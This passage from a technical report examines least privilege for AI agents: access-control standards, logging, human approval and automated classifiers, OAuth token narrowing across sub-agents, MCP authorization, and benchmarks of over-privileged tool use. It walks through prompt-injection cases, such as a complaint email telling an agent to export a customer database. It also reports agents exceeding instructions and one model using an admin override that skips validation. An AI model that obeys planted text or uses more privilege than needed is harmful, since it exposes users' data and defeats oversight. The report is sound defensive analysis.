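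To separate the two kinds of work properly, the company has to separate the contexts. The six agencies suggest defined roles with clear boundaries, such as reader, orchestrator and actuator. In the simplest version, a reading agent has access to the mailbox but no privileged rights. It produces a structured request with, for instance, a ticket number and one of five permitted actions. A second agent, or an ordinary program, receives only that request and carries it out.

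If the reading agent can add free text to the request, that text can include a malicious instruction. Even with a fixed format, an attacker may trick the agent into choosing the wrong action from the list, but the attacker is then limited to those five actions instead of everything the privileged account can do.

Some jobs make this separation awkward. A security agent, one of the possible use cases Booth and colleagues list, might read server logs and block suspicious network addresses. Servers often record parts of the requests they receive, so attackers can influence the text in those logs. The agent's privileged work therefore consists largely of acting on text from outsiders. The organisation can still limit the consequences, for instance by letting the agent block an address for an hour but not rewrite the firewall's rules.

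An auditor can look for this conflict by listing every source that each privileged agent reads and marking those that outsiders can write to. Inboxes, public issue trackers and web search results all qualify. The everyday-use rule is only guidance under ISO, so a marked source does not automatically mean the organisation fails A.8.2. But the organisation should be able to explain why the agent needs both privileged access and that source, and what limits the damage.

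### Agents with more privilege than their users

The department-wide agents already described conflict with AC-6(8), the limit on software that runs above its user's privilege level.

The six agencies give the example of an organisation that grants a software-update agent broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover both, and the logs it deletes may be the ones that would have exposed the insider.

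The most direct remedy is to check the user's rights as well as the agent's. If $P(a)$ is the set of permissions that agent $a$ holds and $P(u)$ is the set that the requesting user $u$ holds, the system allows only

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P(a) \cap P(u)$$

In the patching example, this rule protects the logs, but it may also block the insider's legitimate request, since an ordinary employee often has no right to install patches. Some software exists to let people do things they could not do directly. On Unix systems, for example, an ordinary user can change their own password through a program that runs with administrator rights. This is acceptable because the program does one narrow job and checks the user's identity.

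An organisation can build an agent's tools in the same way. It gives the agent a tool that installs a patch from an approved list on the requester's device, rather than general write access. Only that tool runs with elevated rights, and it has no operation for deleting logs. The organisation can then document an exception to AC-6(8) for the tool, which is much easier to defend than one for an agent that accepts any request in ordinary language.

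The enhancement also presupposes that somebody is running the software. An agent that starts on a schedule, or whenever an email arrives, has no obvious user. Treating the email's sender as the user would give outsiders no rights, but the agent could then do little useful work. In practice the organisation has to give each kind of trigger a small, fixed set of permissions.

When an agent answers in a shared channel, every member can read the reply, so a cautious system would limit the agent to data that all of them may see. An agent may also combine several harmless records into a sensitive answer. Booth and colleagues asked how to determine the sensitivity of such an answer, and whether a given user may receive it.

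An auditor can test this requirement by trying an operation from an ordinary account, confirming that the system refuses it, and then asking the agent to do it. If the agent succeeds, the organisation should have a documented reason.

### Logging

To meet AC-6(9), an organisation can often use PAM software to record a human administrator's whole session, including the commands typed. Recording an agent's tool calls is easier, because they are already structured data. A useful log entry would include the agent, the user, the task, the operation, the resource, the credential and any approval. The organisation also needs to record what the agent read beforehand, because the entry for a payment would not show that a stranger's email prompted it.

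Without that record, an accurate log can still mislead an investigator. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments. Detection is delayed because every log entry shows a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

Fuller logs also create problems. The agencies note that long chains of model output and large contexts produce huge logs, often repetitive and loosely structured. These may also contain personal data or credentials from documents the agent read, so the organisation has to restrict access to the logs. A privileged agent may also be able to alter its own record. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

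### Reviews of an agent that keeps changing

Under AC-6(7), the organisation sets the interval between reviews, and many organisations review privileged access every quarter. This works tolerably well for people, whose duties seldom change more than once a quarter. An agent's tools may change every week, in which case thirteen changes would build up between reviews, and each would go unreviewed for six or seven weeks on average.

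Some of these changes happen without any decision by the organisation. A supplier may add an operation to an existing tool, or a vendor may replace the model. The credential stays the same in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only a list of credentials will miss the change. Replacing the model can also invalidate the original evidence of competence, because the tests were run on the previous model.

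The ISO guidance partly covers this, since it calls for a review after a reorganisation as well as at regular intervals. An organisation could treat a new tool, tool version, model, data source or group of users as equivalent to a reorganisation. The six agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. If the system enforces the list, a changed tool stops working until someone approves the new version, so the review happens before the change takes effect.

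This creates a steady stream of approval requests, perhaps dozens a week in a company with many agents. Software can compare the old and new versions and let through changes that add no permission or source of outside text. Reviewers would then see only changes that add a write operation, a privileged right or a new source. The quarterly review would still be useful for checking things that change more slowly, such as whether the agent still has an owner and whether anyone still needs it.

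If a system creates an agent for a ten-minute task and then deletes it, a quarterly reviewer has to examine the agent's template and the rules for issuing its credentials instead. A good test for both short-lived and long-lived agents is to pick a past date at random and ask which tools and rights the agent had that day. An organisation that cannot answer has not been keeping the record that the ISO guidance calls for.

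### Human approval of individual actions

The approval process in the ISO guidance applies before an organisation grants a right. Many agent products add another step, in which the software pauses and prompts the user to allow a particular command. This looks like a strong control because a person has to approve each action.

Claude Code is a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it asked users to approve every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts and that people stop paying close attention after many requests, a problem it called approval fatigue.

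To judge the control, one has to know how many harmful commands users approved. The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would have approved the same share of commands if 93% of them were harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and the results of an experiment with permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

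The testers were not working on their own projects and nothing real was at stake, so an administrator at work may well be more careful. Anthropic, which was promoting an alternative to manual approval, also commissioned the study. However, the stakes were the same throughout, so they do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%. This makes the fall better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure.

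People also get rid of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A rule that approves every Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can run other commands. These users had replaced approval of single actions with standing access, which they had granted for convenience and nobody else had reviewed.

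Anthropic responded by building "auto mode", which replaces most prompts with automated checks. It allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A language model classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first is a quick test that errs towards blocking, and only actions that fail it go to a slower second stage.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person to decide. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules that users have written. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It kept the mode optional for enterprise customers at that point but planned to make it their default too.

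In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. However, people who received fewer prompts might have examined them more closely.

Anthropic's earlier tests on real data were less favourable. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

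The classifier can help with least privilege. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier detected that the agent had chosen a cloud role with full administrative control. But the classifier checks how an agent uses its rights and does not reduce them, so a mistaken decision still exposes everything the credential allows. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and many privileged actions fall into that category.

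People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those plans were presumably rejected for their quality rather than their security. Approving a plan is also closer to the ISO guidance than approving single commands, because the guidance ties temporary elevation to an approved change or activity. NIST's staff mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce what they call consent fatigue.

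The six agencies recommend keeping human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An organisation that relies on this control should measure how well it works, for example by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and recording how many reviewers refuse it. The results would give an auditor much better evidence than a log full of approvals.

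### Official guidance so far

The six-agency guidance is the most specific official advice of 2026 on agents and privilege, but it does not bind most organisations. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never granting them broad or unrestricted access. A strict reading of this advice rules out most privileged work, because changing permissions or security controls is seldom low-risk. But the guidance also includes advice on issuing credentials for privileged actions, so the agencies probably expect some organisations to give agents privileged access anyway. An organisation that does so should record why it departed from the main recommendation.

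The agencies also want organisations to manage agents within existing security frameworks, although they acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. The natural way to adapt SP 800-53 would be an overlay, a selection of controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST has been working on overlays for AI since 2025. In October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September required federal bodies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

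NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST had published no draft of either by early December 2026. The only overlay text on the project's page was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. Until an agent overlay appears, each organisation has to tailor AC-6 itself and defend its choices, including whether to add AC-6(8).

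A separate NIST project on identity is run by its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products. The NCCoE published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. That month, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. By then the NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and was accepting further comments on a rolling basis.

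The project's newest text is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a blog post of 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, so a persuasive instruction cannot widen its permissions.

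These ten design principles add no requirements to AC-6. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. It plans to demonstrate the principles in enterprise and consumer settings, then publish a practice guide with working examples.

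## Can delegated authority be kept narrow from user to agent to sub-agent?

NIST's tenets call for minimal, temporary access, which is hardest to maintain when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent. The easiest way to give the second agent the authority it needs is to pass along the first agent's token, with all its permissions. OAuth includes a way to issue a token with fewer permissions instead.

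### From consent to a token that names two parties

Suppose Maria, an employee, wants the company assistant to read her mailbox through an MCP server. In the form that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down, an OAuth grant works roughly like this:

1. The assistant calls the mail server without a token. The server refuses. Its reply lists the scopes the assistant needs and leads to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
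2. The assistant opens Maria's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the scopes, the name of the mail server, and a scrambled version of a secret that the assistant has just generated.
3. Maria signs in and approves the request. Her password goes only to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
5. The assistant swaps the code and the original secret for an access token, and sometimes also a refresh token, with which it can get new access tokens later. Anyone who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret.
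6. The assistant attaches the access token to every request, and the mail server checks it each time.

This grant covers only the step from Maria to the assistant. The step from the assistant to a sub-agent can use token exchange, an OAuth extension. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. The assistant sends the authorization server the token it holds and proof of the sub-agent's identity, and asks for a new token for the sub-agent. The standard allows the new token to have a smaller scope but does not require it, so the authorization server's own policy has to require the smaller scope.

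South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends delegated tokens, which name both the user and the agent, over impersonation. A token for a sub-agent that reads Maria's complaints folder might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-reader", "act": { "sub": "assistant" } },
  "scope": "complaints:read",
  "aud": "mail-server",
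  "exp": 1796292300
}
```

| Field | Meaning here | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Maria delegated the authority | Access to mail that Maria may not read, if the server checks her rights |
| `act` (actor) | The mail reader is acting, and the assistant delegated to it | The agent's actions passing as Maria's own |
| `scope` | Read the complaints folder | Reading other folders, or sending and deleting mail |
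| `aud` (audience) | Only the mail server should accept the token | Use of the token at the file store or customer database |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:05 UTC on 3 December 2026 | Use of a leaked token later that day |

The authorization server signs the token, so the mail reader cannot edit these fields. Under RFC 8693, services base their decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors, here the assistant, as information only. A thief who copies the token can use it at the mail server until 10:05, unless the issuer bound it to the mail reader's private key.

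Such tokens also require each agent to have its own identity. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and another 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### One request over three hops

Maria asks the assistant to summarise this week's complaints and save the summary in a shared folder. The assistant, which is the orchestrator, starts the mail reader as a sub-agent, and the mail reader calls the mail server's tool for reading messages. One complaint contains planted instructions to export the customer database and email it to an outside address.

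Suppose first that everyone uses the same token. It lets its holder read and send mail, edit files, query customer records and change code, and all four services accept it for eight hours. When Maria approves, the assistant receives the token and passes it to the mail reader, which presents it to the mail server. If the mail reader follows the planted text, the database and the mail server will both carry out the request because the token is valid. A compromised mail server could also misuse the token at the other three services.

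Now suppose each hop gets a narrower token. Maria approves two tokens for the assistant, one for reading her mailbox and one for writing to the summaries folder, each valid for 30 minutes. The assistant exchanges the mailbox token for the five-minute token shown above and gives the mail reader only that token. If the mail reader follows the planted text, the database rejects the token because its audience is wrong, and the mail server refuses to send the message because the token's scope covers only reading.

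| What a compromised mail reader could do | Same token at every hop | Narrower token at each hop |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Maria's mail and files, and customer records | The complaints folder |
| Send or change | Mail, files and code | Nothing |
| Use a copied token | At four services, for up to eight hours | At the mail server, for up to five minutes |
| Appear in the log as | Maria, or at best the assistant | The mail reader, acting for Maria through the assistant |

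The mail reader, like any separate reading agent, can still pass the planted text to the assistant in its answer, and the assistant has access to the whole mailbox and can write to a shared folder.

### Attenuation as a rule on sets

The narrower tokens follow a rule called attenuation: authority passed on may shrink but never grow. If $C_i$ is the set of permissions available at hop $i$, each hop must satisfy

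$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$$

As Gallo shows, applying the rule at every hop gives $C_n \subseteq \cdots \subseteq C_1 \subseteq C_0$, so the last agent in a chain of any length holds only permissions that the user originally granted. A permission dropped at one hop cannot reappear further down. The mail reader has no write permission to pass on, so if it starts a third agent to save the summary, that agent cannot do so and the work must go back to the assistant. Developers may find this inconvenient, which gives them a reason to grant too much at the start.

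The rule is easy to check when every service describes permissions in the same way. In practice, a mail server might have a scope for reading one folder while the company behind it offers only a scope for reading the whole mailbox. Gallo handles this with a translation $\mathcal{T}$ from one vocabulary to the next, so the rule becomes $C_{i+1} \subseteq \mathcal{T}(C_i)$. The guarantee then depends on somebody writing the translation correctly. If it maps "read complaints" to "read mailbox", the authority grows even though every check passes.

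The rule also applies only to authority that passes down the chain. If the mail reader has its own API key, it can do anything that either the key or the token permits. In Gallo's model, an agent can hold several sources of authority but cannot combine them, so each action must fall within the authority of the request that caused it.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop, which adds delay but lets the server refuse a request that is too broad. Two token formats, Macaroons (2014) and the newer Biscuit, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer.

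A macaroon does this by chaining codes. The service that issues it has a secret key $K$ and a function, HMAC, that combines a key and a message into a code nobody can feasibly reverse. It issues an identifier with a first code, and each restriction $c_i$ (called a caveat) produces the next code:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The assistant holds $s_0$. It adds the caveat "complaints folder only", calculates $s_1$, and gives the mail reader the identifier, the caveat and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The mail reader can add another caveat, such as "for one minute", but it cannot remove the first because that would require $s_0$. The service recalculates the whole chain from $K$ and enforces every caveat. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so services can verify them without holding the secret key.

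These formats prevent a holder from widening its authority but don't require it to narrow that authority before passing it on, so a careless or compromised assistant can hand over its original macaroon. Because the issuer is not notified of new copies, it has no list of them if the user later wants to withdraw access. South therefore considers token exchange suited to centrally managed systems and macaroons or Biscuits suited to decentralised ones.

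### What the MCP specification requires and forbids

MCP's July 2026 revision makes authorization optional. Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP should follow the OAuth rules. Local servers that exchange data with the client through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, which is one reason tokens end up in places where an agent may find them. For the OAuth route, the specification and its companion, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), include these firm rules:

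- The client must name the target server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different one.
- A server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If it calls a mail provider or a code host, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server.
- The client must use the one-time secret in step 2 of the grant, a technique called PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server does not support it.
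- If the authorization server's reply includes its identity, the client must compare it with the server it meant to contact. This keeps a malicious authorization server from obtaining a code that an honest one issued.

MCP's rules on least privilege are only recommendations. Clients "should" request only the scopes they need, and authorization servers "should" issue short-lived tokens. If a server gives no guidance on scopes, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, which is intended to be a minimal set.

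Scopes can also build up over time. When an operation needs more than the current token allows, the client starts a "step-up" and requests the union of its old scopes and the new ones:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{needed}}$$

The step-up procedure keeps earlier scopes to avoid losing permissions that other operations still need, and it has no step that removes a scope after use. An assistant that reads files on Monday, edits them on Tuesday and deletes one on Wednesday would still hold all three permissions on Thursday, when it only has to read. An organisation that wants tokens to match tasks has to start a new grant for each task.

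The specification covers the relationship between a client and a server. South notes that servers often rely on custom code to authenticate to the services behind them. The July revision has no rule requiring authority to narrow as it passes along a chain of agents. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed agent identity and enterprise-ready security among the maintainers' priorities for future releases.

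Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the revisions. Zhou and colleagues studied 7,973 live remote servers and found that over 40% offered tools with no authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

Work at the IETF is also unfinished. OAuth 2.1, which MCP relies on, is still a draft. A separate draft called AIMS combines existing standards into an architecture for agents, with credentials that carry two identities and explicit management of an agent's life cycle. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, it was an individual submission to an IETF working group, and its security sections had yet to be written.

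### "Delegation Without Trust"

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) provide the most direct test of how these pieces fit together. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra privileges after prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. From these they derive eight requirements, including attenuation, revocation, and enforcement outside the model.

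They first built a default system in which all agents shared one broad token and the model decided whether an action was allowed. All four attacks succeeded, as expected when the attacker controls the model that grants permission. They then examined three popular agent frameworks. They ran the scenario in LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the eight requirements by default. These frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems, so developers have to add the controls themselves.

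Dantuluri and Sundi also compared existing standards with their requirements. The table gives their ratings for five of the eight. SPIFFE gives running software a short-lived cryptographic identity, and DPoP binds a token to its holder's key.

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Can only narrow | Useless if stolen | Short-lived | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
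| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Macaroons and Biscuits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear |

The ratings are interpretations of the specifications, and some are debatable. The paper rates revocation in MCP as partial in one place and absent in another, and its two assessments of MCP also differ on key rotation and audit. The broader conclusion, that no single standard meets all eight requirements, does not depend on those entries.

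Their own solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. At each hop it issues a short-lived token with fewer permissions, bound to the receiving agent's identity, and it checks every tool call. It blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 attempts to break its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared a token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

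The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects the experiment's setup. The broker allows exactly the delegated task, so the average reach equals the average size of the generated tasks. The more useful finding is that reach stays the same as a company adds systems, whereas it grows with a shared token. The forgery test shows little more than the absence of a gross bug, since random guesses against a sound signature practically never succeed. An attacker who could present the victim's identity could use a stolen token. The experiment used no live model, and the authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles.

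Dantuluri and Sundi define the confused deputy threat as an agent using authority it legitimately holds to serve an attacker's goal. A broker that checks permissions can stop this only if the misuse falls outside the narrowed grant.

### "Overlaying Governance"

A token's contents are fixed once the authorization server issues it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes keeping delegations in a central graph of relationships and checking the graph at each request. Many companies already decide access this way, with entries such as "Alice may view this folder". The proposal adds agents to the graph without changing the rules for people.

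An agent may then view a document $o$ only if it belongs to two sets. $D(o)$ contains the agents that a valid chain of delegations connects to a person who may view the document. $S(o)$ contains the agents with an active session in the relevant project or department. The permitted agents are

$$A(o) = D(o) \cap S(o)$$

In the paper's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent until midnight, and the planner delegates document reading to an agent called DocReader. The check succeeds because Alice may view the design document, the chain from her to DocReader is intact, and DocReader has a session in the right department. If the document contains an instruction to push code to production, DocReader cannot comply, because it received no authority over the code. The planner would have to delegate that separately to a coding agent, though DocReader's report could still mislead it into doing so.

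Ibrahim and Li prove that every access the system grants to an agent can be traced through a valid delegation chain and an active session to a person who has the same permission. They do not prove that each delegation is narrower than the one before. The published rules use the same delegation relation for every kind of permission, so DocReader can be limited to reading only by a condition attached to its delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave each organisation to define which scopes are smaller than others.

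They tested speed on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as without the agent rules, because a few checks were much slower. These delays seem acceptable, but every tool has to consult the central system, which is difficult once an agent uses another company's services.

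### Revocation in the middle of a task

If Maria notices something wrong at 10:01, she wants the mail reader to stop immediately. In Ibrahim and Li's system, an administrator deletes the delegation and the next check fails. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejects any token derived from a revoked one. Both work because every call passes through a central component.

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will accept it until 10:05. An agent making two calls a second could make 480 more in those four minutes. The problem is worse with macaroons and Biscuits, because agents may have created further copies without the issuer's knowledge. South calls revocation down such a chain largely unsolved. One partial remedy is the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that systems use to notify one another of security events almost immediately. Another is to limit a credential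 to a number of operations, say 20, so that the maximum damage is known in advance. Services then have to keep a shared count, so they lose some of the independence that made offline tokens attractive.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has moved half the files in a folder when its access ends, it can neither finish the job nor move them back. The organisation needs a separate way to recover, such as a record of changes that an administrator can use to reverse them.

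### Agents that outlast whoever started them

Long tasks make it harder to tell when authority should end. Anthropic released a feature called Tasks for Claude on 24 November 2026. According to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*, it lets an MCP server run an entire agent loop in the background while Claude continues with other work. The background agent may still be running after the orchestrator that requested the work has finished.

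Under MCP, a server may not pass along the token it receives. It uses its own token for the services behind it, so revoking the orchestrator's token does not by itself revoke the server's. The server has to record which grant each background job depends on and stop the job when that grant ends. A refresh token creates a similar problem if an employee leaves the company while an agent keeps renewing access in that employee's name.

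South therefore distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent. Removal means deleting its identity at the central identity provider, notifying every connected system, and clearing the agent from their access lists. Otherwise the agent may keep "orphaned" privileges that nobody is responsible for. South also recommends procedures for transferring an agent to a new owner, so that managing it does not depend on one employee.

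An agent may also need a new permission while its user is asleep. With an OpenID protocol called CIBA, the agent sends a request to the user's phone and works on something else until the user answers. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep pace with autonomous agents, since people would have to answer too many requests.

These procedures are hardest to enforce across company boundaries. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation has unilateral control only where it governs every agent involved. If the assistant has delegated work to a supplier's agent, Maria's company can stop accepting that agent's requests, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to stop the agent itself.

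### Authority and purpose

Even if every hop narrows authority correctly and revocation is immediate, a token shows only who may perform an operation. Gallo proposes adding evidence that each step continues the request that started the chain. Two identical operations by the same agent would then count as different if they came from different requests. This would stop an agent from using one user's authority to serve another. Gallo leaves the cryptographic design of that evidence to other work.

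Such evidence would not solve the problem of planted text, because the mail reader encounters it while carrying out Maria's request. Suppose the sender of one complaint asks for the summary to include the bank details that another customer sent in. The mail reader is allowed to read both messages, and the assistant is allowed to write to the summaries folder. All the tokens are valid, each is narrower than the one before, and the log correctly links every step to Maria. Her colleagues can now read a customer's bank details in a shared folder. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent as one of five gaps that no current technology closes, and none of the checks in this example compares what the agents did with what Maria wanted.

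## How much more privilege do agents hold and use than their tasks need?

Narrow tokens help only if someone knows which permissions to leave out. The agent also has to avoid choosing the most powerful tool it still has. Let $H$ be the set of permissions an agent holds, $U$ the set it uses and $N$ the set its task needs. The excess it holds is $H \setminus N$, and the excess it uses is $U \setminus N$.

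Logs record the privileges an agent uses, and an administrator can list at least some of the privileges it holds, but no system records which privileges its tasks need. Studies of unused permissions therefore tend to compare the privileges held with those used and treat the difference as excess.

### Permissions that identities hold

Two figures often used to argue for tighter agent permissions come from studies that did not measure AI agents. One study found that cloud identities use only 1% of their permissions, and the other found that 99.8% of some 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

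The 1% figure comes from a report that Microsoft published in March 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*, the report covers both user accounts and workload identities, which are the logins of applications, scripts and other software. The major cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions between them, so an identity that held all of them could use 400 and still be at 1%. According to a summary by CPS-VO, a website for researchers, more than half of all identities had access to everything, and over 60% were inactive. The inactive identities would pull the average down if Microsoft included them.

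The 2021 edition of Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. In 2024, Microsoft again found that more than half of cloud identities had access to all permissions and resources. Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings. *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published* (Simons, 2023), which announced the 2023 results, recommended the company's own permissions-management product as a remedy.

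An unused permission may still be necessary. A company may go years without restoring a database from backup, but somebody still needs permission to do it. The 1% figure is good evidence that organisations grant access far more broadly than people and software use it, but it doesn't show that they could safely remove the other 99%.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 GitHub repositories and classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged because they had read-write access to the repository instead of read-only access. A share this high suggests that most maintainers had kept a default setting. Organisations may well leave agents on default permissions too, although a workflow's needs are much easier to establish because its steps are fixed.

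For agents, the earlier count of what one GitHub token allows is a worked example, not a survey. Researchers have also started to examine MCP servers, as in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026). Auditing a server can show what its tools can do, but working out how much of that is excess also requires knowing which tasks people give the agent.

Even when the task is known, $N$ may have more than one correct value. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analyses the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, about 30% to 33% of tasks had several minimal sets of permissions, and those sets always authorised different operations. The share for Google was 3.2%. Suppose an agent needs a meeting time that appears in both a calendar and an email. Permission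 to read either source would be enough, and neither permission includes the other. AC-6 requires only that access be necessary for the task, so it doesn't determine which permission the approver should choose.

### Asking a model what a task needs

An organisation could ask the model to work out which permissions a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. The model reads the instruction, inspects the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task, and programs test whether the task and a possible attack would succeed under the model's policy.

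*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarises the results as showing that frontier models both withheld access that tasks required and granted access that tasks did not require. This combination is harder to correct than granting too much access alone, because tightening the whole policy would break even more tasks. According to the research digest PulseAugur, Yan and colleagues propose having the model write a broad policy first and tighten it in a separate step.

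File permissions in a terminal are a fairly easy case because the files are there to inspect. An agent that works across a mailbox, a code host and a customer database would have to predict its operations on data it has not yet seen.

### ToolPrivBench

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured which privileges agents use when they already hold more than they need. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, appeared in June and contains 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent receives an ordinary request and six simulated tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Any one of the six can complete the task alone.

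In one scenario, a user asks the agent to raise a service's rate limit from 100 to 500 in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent has three tools that make the change through normal procedures. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, used an administrator override that skips validation without first trying any of those tools.

The results depend on the lower-privilege tools being sufficient for the tasks, so Yang and colleagues had two language models judge every tool and kept only those that both judged sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios where a lower-privilege tool could not do the job or the difference in privilege was unclear.

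Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and let $S_i$ be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in S_i \quad \text{such that} \quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

Tool use is over-privileged when a weaker tool would still do. In practice, Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if, within a five-turn limit, the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three weaker ones.

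They also made the first call to each lower-privilege tool return a temporary error, such as a message that the service was briefly unavailable. A second call to the same tool succeeded. The errors never concerned permissions, so they gave the agent no reason to think it needed more authority. The higher-privilege tools worked the first time.

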